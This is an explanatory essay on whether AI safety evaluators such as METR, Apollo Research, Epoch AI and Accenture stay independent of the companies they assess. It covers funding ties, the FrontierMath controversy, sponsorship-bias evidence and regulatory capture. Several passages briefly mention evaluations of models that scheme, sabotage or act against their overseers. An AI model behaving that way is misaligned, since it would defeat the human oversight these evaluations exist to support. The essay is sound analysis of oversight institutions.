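METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for donations, however, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR has raised large sums despite the stricter rule. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its first large grant, in October 2024, was $17 million, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. An evaluator can evidently grow without charging the companies it assesses, at least while donors are worried about AI. However, the commitments are only promises, and donors may pay them over several years.

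METR does accept "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it use their models without charge. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the earlier appeal, METR listed free access among its conflicting incentives and said that several companies provided it even when METR wasn't running an evaluation for them.

The money involved is modest by METR's current standards. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth roughly $400,000, and METR could presumably pay for ordinary use of public models if a company stopped providing it for free. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so METR still needs the company's agreement even though its rule removes the company's payment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that outside evaluation typically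 happens when a company agrees to it or commissions it, so the practice depends on the goodwill of a few firms.

METR also receives some government money. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. A company that disliked one of METR's findings could point out that METR earns money from a regulator.

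A more common complaint is about METR's ties to Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence, citing its links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Some of METR's funding is linked to people who invested in Anthropic. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in its first large funding round, announced in 2021, and Eric Schmidt as another participant. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also funds METR. Donors who still own Anthropic shares would lose money if a METR report badly damaged the company.

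Donors who hold Anthropic shares may care more about honest scrutiny than about those shares. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments in detail, which is fairly good evidence that it is in fact independent of Anthropic. The criticism does less to make METR appear independent, because sceptics can always say that METR would have been harsher if it had different donors.

### Evaluators who charge

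Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, and argues that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

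These rules make it harder for a company to buy a particular result, but they can't remove Apollo's interest in being hired again. Although a fee fixed in advance doesn't depend on what Apollo finds this time, the next contract might, and Apollo knows this without being threatened. METR has a similar worry about being invited back, but a paid evaluator could lose income as well as access.

Charging does have advantages. An evaluator that earns its own money is less vulnerable to donors losing interest in its subject. Fees can also pay for far more testing than donations can, which would matter if every large developer had to hire an outside evaluator.

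Accenture has much closer ties to the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include red-teaming, alignment checks and safeguard tests, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

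The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, with training on the model for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic also said the two companies had agreed to invest together in a centre to design new AI products for Accenture's clients.

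If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for business use, the finding would hurt sales at its parent company, Accenture. This conflict would remain even if Accenture evaluated Claude for free. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a strength. That knowledge may well help Faculty find problems that a research nonprofit would miss, but Accenture acquired much of it by selling AI to those businesses.

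The researchers' open letter of September 2026 rules out this kind of arrangement. It says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, should not belong to AI companies or take orders from them, and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first of these tests regardless of what it finds. METR passes all three, and Apollo's published rules are consistent with them.

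| Evaluator | Money from companies it assesses | Other financial interests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free use of companies' models |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Refuses other grants and investments from clients |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Owns some AI and semiconductor shares |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays for the work directly | Sells services built on Claude |

### Former employers and possible future ones

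Many evaluators know the companies well because they used to work there. The founders of METR and AVERI, for example, worked at OpenAI. A former employee knows which questions to ask and which answers sound rehearsed. But she may also have friends at the company or a grievance against it, and either could bias her.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. AI companies pay part of their staff's wages in shares, and people who leave may keep them. An evaluator with shares in Anthropic gains if a report reassures Anthropic's customers and investors. She may also gain from a report that makes OpenAI look careless, so keeping her off only Anthropic's evaluations would not fully solve the problem. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

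An organisation can own shares too. Epoch AI says in *Funders* that it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor companies within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible, and diversification gives Epoch little reason to favour one company over another. But Epoch also publishes forecasts of AI progress, and its investments would probably gain if investors became more optimistic about AI.

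Hopes for a future job are harder to regulate, because nobody has to declare them. Researchers move to AI companies often enough for ambitious colleagues to notice. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak both joined OpenAI from outside organisations, and several GovAI alumni have gone to AI companies. A researcher who might later apply to OpenAI has some reason to soften criticism of the company. But companies may want to hire someone whose criticism was accurate, and Balesni and Korbak kept criticising OpenAI while working there until it dismissed them.

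METR tries to make leaving for a company less tempting. Its *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But a nonprofit can't offer shares, and at a company whose value is rising quickly, shares can be worth far more than a salary.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company, or who wants to, would rule out many of the people best able to do the job.

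### A few donors and a shared view of risk

Research bodies that avoid company money often depend on the same few philanthropists. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it has given about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the funding the newsletter could track. The estimate is rough and the newsletter has no obvious editorial checks, but few people dispute that Coefficient Giving is the biggest donor in the field.

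Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which has provided about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in large donations that Epoch lists. That total counts donations of at least $70,000 with a stated amount, and almost half of it came in a single grant in October 2026. It leaves out small gifts and client fees, so Coefficient Giving's share of all Epoch's income is lower. METR names a wider range of supporters, including the Pew and Packard foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

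A large donor can influence research without asking for a particular result. Researchers learn which subjects attract grants, and those who want to study something else may never start an organisation. Evidence of this is difficult to find because research that was never done leaves no record.

Some of the donors have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt all took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, so a research body that avoids money from AI companies may still take money from their investors.

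Many of these organisations also agree about which dangers matter most. METR, Apollo and Redwood, for example, all study the risk of AI acting against the people in charge of it. An evaluator worried mainly about discrimination, children's use of chatbots or job losses might ask very different questions about the same product.

Anthropic shares many of METR's concerns about losing control of AI, and this could bias an assessment. METR might accept Anthropic's description of a danger too easily because both start from similar assumptions, or both might exaggerate the danger because each treats the other's agreement as confirmation. Either mistake could happen without any payment, and disclosing donors would not reveal it.

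Researchers in the field don't agree on everything, though. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing AI companies had contributors from METR, Apollo, Epoch, GovAI, Transluce and SaferAI, which shows how closely the field is connected. But one of the four kinds of risk it wants auditors to cover is harm that emerges from society's use of AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Epoch AI's staff are split on whether AI progress will be good for the world, and the organisation makes no policy recommendations. Researchers can also share a belief because the evidence supports it. A shared belief becomes a problem for independence when nobody with the money and access to test it wants to do so.

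### The FrontierMath benchmark

The FrontierMath case shows how undisclosed funding can damage trust in a benchmark even without evidence that anyone altered a result. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December with a score of just over 25%. The public learned around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

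OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The contract gave the two sides these rights:

- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
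- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before revealing publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 presentation. It then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen many of the solutions.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had reason to feel misled. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post described by The Decoder. The post argues that they should have been told, before deciding whether to take part, that their problems might help a company improve its models. It also cites a November news article that said the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

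Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to disclose. OpenAI's contract does not fully excuse Epoch's silence towards the mathematicians. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and he pointed to the set with hidden solutions as a further safeguard. Outsiders could not check a verbal promise. The forum user bruce, citing Epoch's mathematician Elliot Glazer, pointed out that the hidden set did not yet exist. Epoch AI confirmed that it was still finalising the set.

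Epoch had therefore lost its independence in appearance, since a reasonable reader who knew about the contract would have wanted more information before trusting the o3 score. There is less reason to doubt its independence in fact. The contract left Epoch free to publish whatever scores it found, and in April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. An evaluator determined to please its client could have withheld that result. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with much more computing power.

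OpenAI's access to the problems was a separate concern. Even if Epoch was honest, it couldn't guarantee that the benchmark was fair to all companies when one of them could study most of the answers.

Epoch promised to publish its industry sponsors and data-access agreements, and to tell contributors about them before they started work. Its funding page now lists paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI, though for simplicity it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI since the controversy, and in 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data.

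### Whether such ties bias findings

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on whether funding influences findings, because thousands of drug trials name their sponsors. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. No comparable study seems to have tested whether AI evaluators go easier on companies that pay them.

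Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies reported that it worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

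The sponsored studies were about as well designed as the others by the usual checks, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Poor technique therefore didn't explain the difference. The bias may instead come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

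The review compared existing studies, so it could not assign sponsors at random. Manufacturers may prefer to pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. The evidence on side effects was also too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Drug companies often design the trials they sponsor and control the resulting data. The closest equivalent in AI is a company's own testing, which produces most of the evaluations in system cards. An outside evaluator who chooses her own tests is more independent. The medical findings apply more directly when the company sets the questions, as OpenAI did in the gpt-oss review, because a narrow question can produce a reassuring answer even if the evaluator is honest.

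Experiments with auditors suggest that a tie to a client can bias the judgement of someone who is trying to be honest. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a study in which students read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and some the buyer's. The researchers then asked the auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value, and rewarded them for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave values 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors.

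The researchers also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American firms. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for a different company. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman noted that people's private estimates in such experiments leaned the same way as their public ones, and concluded that people believed their own biased judgements.

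These situations were artificial. The students had no careers at stake, and the professionals were imagining a client, without the colleagues, lawsuits and regulators that might restrain them in practice. But a real client relationship could produce a stronger bias, since it lasts for years and involves real money. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, and an auditor has much less room for bias when the accounts are plainly false.

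AI safety evaluators have to make many ambiguous judgments, such as whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, and how much they can conclude from a survey of a company's employees. If the results for auditors also apply to evaluators, they could lean towards the company's view without noticing, and their sincere assurance that they felt no pressure would be weak evidence that the company hadn't influenced them.

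A rule against payment may not be enough to prevent this. The students leaned towards their clients after briefly playing a role, and an unpaid evaluator who spends eleven weeks among a company's staff might also come to share their views. Disclosure has limits too, since readers in the experiments by Thaler and colleagues who knew that a sender had a reason to exaggerate still didn't correct for it enough.

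Researchers could test more directly whether evaluators' conclusions depend on who hires them. They could give two groups of evaluators the same evidence about an AI model, telling one group that the developer had hired them and the other that an insurer had. The evidence could not explain any difference between the groups' conclusions. Comparing real reports would be harder, because companies choose whom to hire or invite, and paid and unpaid evaluators rarely examine the same model with the same access.

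## Capture and the case against close engagement

Some critics of METR, Apollo and similar bodies fear that years of working with AI companies gradually make an evaluator useful to the companies and useless to everyone else, a process usually called capture. They consider this worse than bias in a single report and think researchers should keep their distance.

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply it when an industry, by its own "intent and action", "consistently or repeatedly" turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A research body doesn't make regulations, so capture would mean that, over a long period, it chose its questions, findings and wording to suit the companies it examined, at the public's expense.

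A conflict of interest, such as owning a company's shares, isn't capture, because the evaluator's reports may all still be fair. Nor is agreeing with a company. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low, but it gave its reasons and listed the remaining problems with the company's report. A compromise over wording can also be harmless. METR removed one comparison from its gpt-oss review at OpenAI's request and kept its conclusions. It would look much more like capture if METR stopped making such comparisons because it expected OpenAI to object, and avoided other awkward subjects for years.

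Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily, often because an industry had a motive. They expect anyone who alleges it to give a falsifiable account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has suggested in the Stigler Center's online publication ProMarket that statutes can stand in for it, but few laws yet describe what a good evaluation of an AI model should contain.

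Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. So even proof that companies influence METR's reports would not show that the public would be better off without the reports.

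### Material, informational and cultural capture

In material capture, a company can influence a watchdog with incentives such as money or a future job, or with threats such as political or legal retaliation. For an evaluator that refuses company money, the most obvious threat is losing access.

Informational capture happens when overseers depend on an industry for their knowledge of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise get it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. It considers AI especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Evaluators working inside a company can face the same problem. METR and Redwood began their Hugging Face investigation with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received a fuller set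 only after questioning how OpenAI had compiled the data.

Cultural capture can happen without bribes or misleading documents. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that American bank regulators were prone to see problems as bankers did. People more readily accept an opinion from someone who they feel belongs to their own group, has higher status, or knows them socially. Even arbitrary labels can have this effect. In one experiment Kwak reviews, researchers gave people a trivia quiz and then called some of them "stars", effectively at random. Other players then offered the stars more money.

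Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who actually worked for the agency that regulated the bank. Regulators usually station staff inside such institutions, and Kwak thinks this explains the remark. Anthropic has compared its arrangement for embedded evaluators to this kind of supervision.

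Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admits that the hard part of his research was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators' own views about the world. An evaluator who agrees with Anthropic after months among its staff may have absorbed their views, held them already, or been convinced by the evidence.

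### What 17 experts said about company influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

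| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
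| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content or co-hosting media events |

The counts show what a small, non-random group of experts considered important, not how much any channel changed policy. The list the experts saw probably influenced their answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but otherwise their ideas of the public interest varied.

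Older theories of capture mostly describe companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three of the interviewees discussed anything like this. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sound more alarmed in a more recent study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about major AI events for methods of influence. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that a company tried to influence a policy, but they are much weaker evidence that the policy changed as a result.

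Both studies are about government policy, but Wei and colleagues also discuss AI auditors and evaluators as "private regulators" that companies might capture. One interviewee pointed out that auditors and company staff attend the same events. Another said that companies can support people who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. This makes capture hard to detect, because a company that gives access only to evaluators who share its outlook can get favorable reports even if those evaluators are honest.

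Some interviewees also worried that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation. METR had proposed the idea behind that policy. METR could count the policy as influence on Anthropic, but the policy may also have helped Anthropic influence the government.

### The argument in four steps

The case against close engagement doesn't require a corrupt evaluator or a threatening company. It rests on four claims:

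1. A research body needs a company's cooperation to study its unreleased models and internal practices.
2. The company can withdraw that cooperation at little cost.
3. The research body anticipates this and softens its questions or wording.
4. Outsiders cannot tell that it has done so.

If all four are true, the public should be wary of reassuring reports from any body that works closely with the companies. Those reports would mislead readers even if the companies neither intended this nor did anything to cause it, so the situation would not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

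Research bodies need companies' cooperation for some of their work, such as examining unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Epoch AI can collect data on chips and data centres without a company's approval, and METR used publicly available tools in its trial with software developers. An organisation with a varied research programme can lose one company's cooperation and still have plenty to study.

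AI companies can easily do without outside evaluators, as the history of model testing shows. In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone on releasing models. Ending the cooperation also saved some effort, since Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support".

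AI companies would probably find it harder to refuse cooperation with outside evaluators now. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host them, so either company would have to explain a refusal to journalists and its own staff. The one clear test so far is encouraging. METR published a very critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave METR employee-like access.

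A company can also influence an evaluator without ending its access, by steering it towards subjects that are safer for the company. Economists who study companies can face a similar problem. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales argues that economists who want private data must build a reputation for treating their sources nicely. Uber shared data for a study, written partly by current and former Uber staff, which found that flexible schedules greatly benefited its workers. ProMarket's *Uber and the Sherlock Holmes Principle* calls the study well executed and notes that Uber had no right to dispute its findings. But in The Politic's *An Interview with Luigi Zingales*, Zingales says that Uber refused to give data to a colleague who wanted to study fatal accidents. Published studies can therefore contribute to a misleading picture of a company even if each one is honest.

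AI companies also choose what outsiders examine. METR's agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 was narrower than METR had proposed, and none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. There may be good practical reasons for these limits, but an evaluator that is free to publish whatever it finds still can't report findings on questions it wasn't able to investigate.

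### Do evaluators soften their findings?

The best evidence that evaluators feel this pressure is METR and Redwood's admission that concern about future invitations affected their Hugging Face report. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay critical of evaluators, goes further, reporting that unnamed insiders feared any public criticism of the companies would lose them access to models. This is hearsay, and the essay's author advises ControlAI, a campaign group that the essay recommends to donors as an alternative to evaluators. Even so, the reported fear is consistent with what METR and Redwood admitted.

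METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence against capture, because they show that METR will publish findings a company dislikes. In November 2026, METR publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator also has a selfish reason to be critical occasionally. If its reports were always favourable, few people would believe them, and the company would gain little from its approval.

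However, METR's criticism has often concerned the quality of Anthropic's evidence, and in several reviews METR agreed that the risk itself was low. An honest evaluator would reach the same conclusion if the risk really was low, so the agreement doesn't count against METR. But the reviews can't show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release, a finding that would hurt a company much more than criticism of a survey.

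The pressure can also affect a project before the writing starts. An evaluator who expects a company to refuse a question about its management may propose a test of the model instead. This is harder for a colleague to notice than a softened sentence because there is no earlier draft to compare.

Outsiders can detect some distortions. Once a model is public, other researchers can test it. Epoch AI, for example, retested o3 and reported a much lower score than OpenAI had. Company staff can contradict a false statement, though they may risk their jobs. METR and Redwood described the limits of their Hugging Face investigation in unusual detail, and critics drew much of their material from that description. Readers have far less evidence to check a report against when it concerns an internal system that only one evaluator has seen.

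Even with full access to the drafts, it might be hard to say why an evaluator changed a sentence. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes. An evaluator might delete a harsh claim because they want to please the company, the company pointed out a mistake, or a colleague found the paragraph too long.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, nobody has shown that companies have captured METR or a similar body. There is good evidence of pressure and some evidence that it affects drafting, but not that a company has deliberately and repeatedly shifted a body's conclusions. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard may miss real cases.

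### How withheld findings weaken a clean report

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader could lose if an evaluator hid some of its bad findings.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An evaluator's tests catch 80% of the flawed models, or 160, and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator publishes everything it finds, the 800 sound models and the 40 with undetected flaws all get clean reports. A model with a clean report therefore has about a 5% chance of being flawed.

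Now suppose the evaluator sometimes finds a flaw but issues a clean report anyway:

| Bad findings withheld | Models with a clean report | Flawed models among them | Chance that a "clean" model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 40 | 5% |
| 10% | 856 | 56 | 7% |
| 50% | 920 | 120 | 13% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the evaluator withholds every bad finding, readers learn nothing from a clean report, since the chance of a flaw is still 20%. If it withholds half, a clean report is still useful, but only if readers allow for the missing findings. Readers who trust the evaluator completely will put the chance of a flaw at 5% when it is 13%.

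By the same arithmetic, an honest evaluator should care about appearances. Suppose an evaluator publishes everything, but readers think there is a 50% chance that it hides all its bad findings. After a clean report, they should put the chance of a flaw at 13%, the same as if the evaluator really hid half of its bad findings. Its work loses much of its value because readers can't tell whether to trust it.

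A bad finding remains fully credible in this example because the tests never produce false alarms. Real tests sometimes do, but a reader who suspects that an evaluator favours a company still has good reason to take its criticism of that company seriously.

Besides publishing or hiding a flaw, real evaluators can call it "moderate", mention it only late in a long report, or say that more research is needed. These choices probably do less damage than falsely reporting no flaws, but they are easier to excuse.

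### Lending credibility and delaying laws

In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for government supervision, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Some critics think AI evaluators now satisfy demands for oversight of AI companies in the same way. Carpenter and Moss discuss Olney's letter but warn that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, not that the railroads ever controlled the commission.

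ControlAI's adviser argues in the essay that evaluations make sense only if a law prevents companies from deploying dangerous systems. Without such a law, the adviser argues, companies get free testing and good publicity, while evaluators attract money and people that could have gone to campaigns for regulation. The adviser knew of no case in which outside evaluations had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

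In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht was friendlier to evaluations but worried that they get people used to not acting on warnings. When OpenAI's o1 was new, he saw companies publish worrying test results and then release the models anyway. He argued that if the results showed serious danger, evaluators should have called on the companies to stop, and that if they only gave early warning about future models, dramatic reports would make people less likely to listen later. He wanted each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation about release, from evaluators or someone else.

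Replies to the essay point out that legislators can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist. Recent American laws give this view some support. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. California created a system for approving evaluators in September but doesn't require companies to use them. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

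These laws make it hard to argue that evaluations have prevented regulation altogether. They don't show that evaluators helped, since the laws may owe more to public alarm about AI, and evaluators may still have delayed or weakened regulation. Measuring crowding out would require knowing what donors and staff would have done without evaluators to fund or join. Nobody seems to have tried to find out, and some of those researchers might have gone to AI companies instead of campaigning.

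The essay also accuses evaluators of shifting the burden of proof. It argues that a company should have to show that its work won't cause human extinction, whereas evaluators let the company proceed until someone demonstrates a danger. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests can't establish that a system is safe, so a lack of bad findings is weak reassurance.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are less open to this objection, because METR starts with the company's own argument for safety and looks for gaps in it. But in its May 2026 review, METR itself supplied some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's report.

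One reply to the essay compares AI with medicines. American law did not require drug makers to prove both safety and effectiveness until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. Evaluators could similarly help prepare for a stricter AI law. The comparison is less reassuring to people who think the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from.

### A shared and narrow view of risk

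Companies and evaluators may also agree too easily about what needs testing. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that outside evaluation has developed around frontier companies, their models and catastrophic risks. Ordinary uses get less attention. An employer might use a model to draft emails or to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. Tests done at the developer can't show how the employer's whole system will treat applicants, and the employer rarely has the information it would need from the developer to run its own tests.

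One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that the focus on generating text and images lets other uses, such as policing, surveillance and war, escape attention. Companies can then treat those uses as somebody else's problem.

Evaluators can reasonably reply that nobody can test everything. Few organisations know how to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the harm might be irreversible, whereas existing agencies and courts already deal with discrimination in hiring. *Key Institutional Considerations* was also written by people who work for organisations involved in evaluation, which might gain from a wider definition of the job. But companies choose which evaluators to admit, so specialists in other harms may never get the same access.

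The essay by ControlAI's adviser makes almost the opposite complaint, that evaluators say too little about extinction. It reports that a Google search for the word found no results on the UK institute's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. This is a crude measure because it misses similar language, such as METR's description of its mission in terms of "catastrophic risks" and "a global catastrophe".

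The critics do share one concern, that companies largely decide what evaluators examine. Evaluators who test a particular model usually take for granted that the company will keep building more capable ones, and they can do their job very well without asking whether the company should.

Capture may not always make reports more reassuring, because alarming results can also suit a company. Leicht points out that evidence that a model can scheme or plan supports OpenAI's claim to be making progress towards human-level AI. An evaluator could therefore help a company's publicity while believing that it was warning the public.

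### The costs of staying outside

A research body that refuses to work with companies avoids many of these pressures but learns much less about their unreleased systems. For example, METR could tell the public how close Anthropic privately thought it was to doubling its research speed only because Anthropic had given it access.

Outsiders also make more mistakes. AI Lab Watch wrote its 2024 post partly because many people in AI safety wrongly believed that METR had continuing access to unreleased models. Specialists who were wrong about something so basic could easily misjudge a company's private safeguards. Such mistakes give companies an excuse to dismiss accurate criticism.

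Staying outside can also make it harder to get a hearing. METR's advice on gpt-oss reached the people running OpenAI's tests before the release. But a research body can decline to inspect a company's secrets and still talk to the company, and critics without special access sometimes succeed. The safe-harbour proposal says this happened with OpenAI.

Keeping a distance from AI companies does not guarantee independence either. A campaign group depends on donors and supporters, who may expect alarming news and lose interest if a new model turns out to be fairly safe. Carpenter and Moss mostly discuss industry, but they accept that activists and labour unions can also shape regulation to suit their own interests.

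A partly compromised evaluator can be better or worse than none, depending on what would happen without it. In the invented example, an evaluator that withholds half its bad findings still exposes 80 of the 200 flawed models. If companies would otherwise have released all 1,000 models, and they hold back those 80 because of the reports, 120 flawed models reach the public instead of 200. But if the law barred every model from release until an evaluator cleared it, the same evaluator would let through 120 flawed models that would otherwise not have been released. Companies can currently release most models without anyone's permission, so close engagement can do good even if evaluators withhold some findings, provided that companies act on the rest and the clean reports don't delay a stricter law.

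## Safeguards for independence and how well they work

Proposals for keeping evaluators independent of AI companies include not letting companies choose their evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest, restricting who may evaluate, and requiring evaluation by law. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on AI companies, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

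In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

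The old system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

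The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, known as back-checks.
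- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

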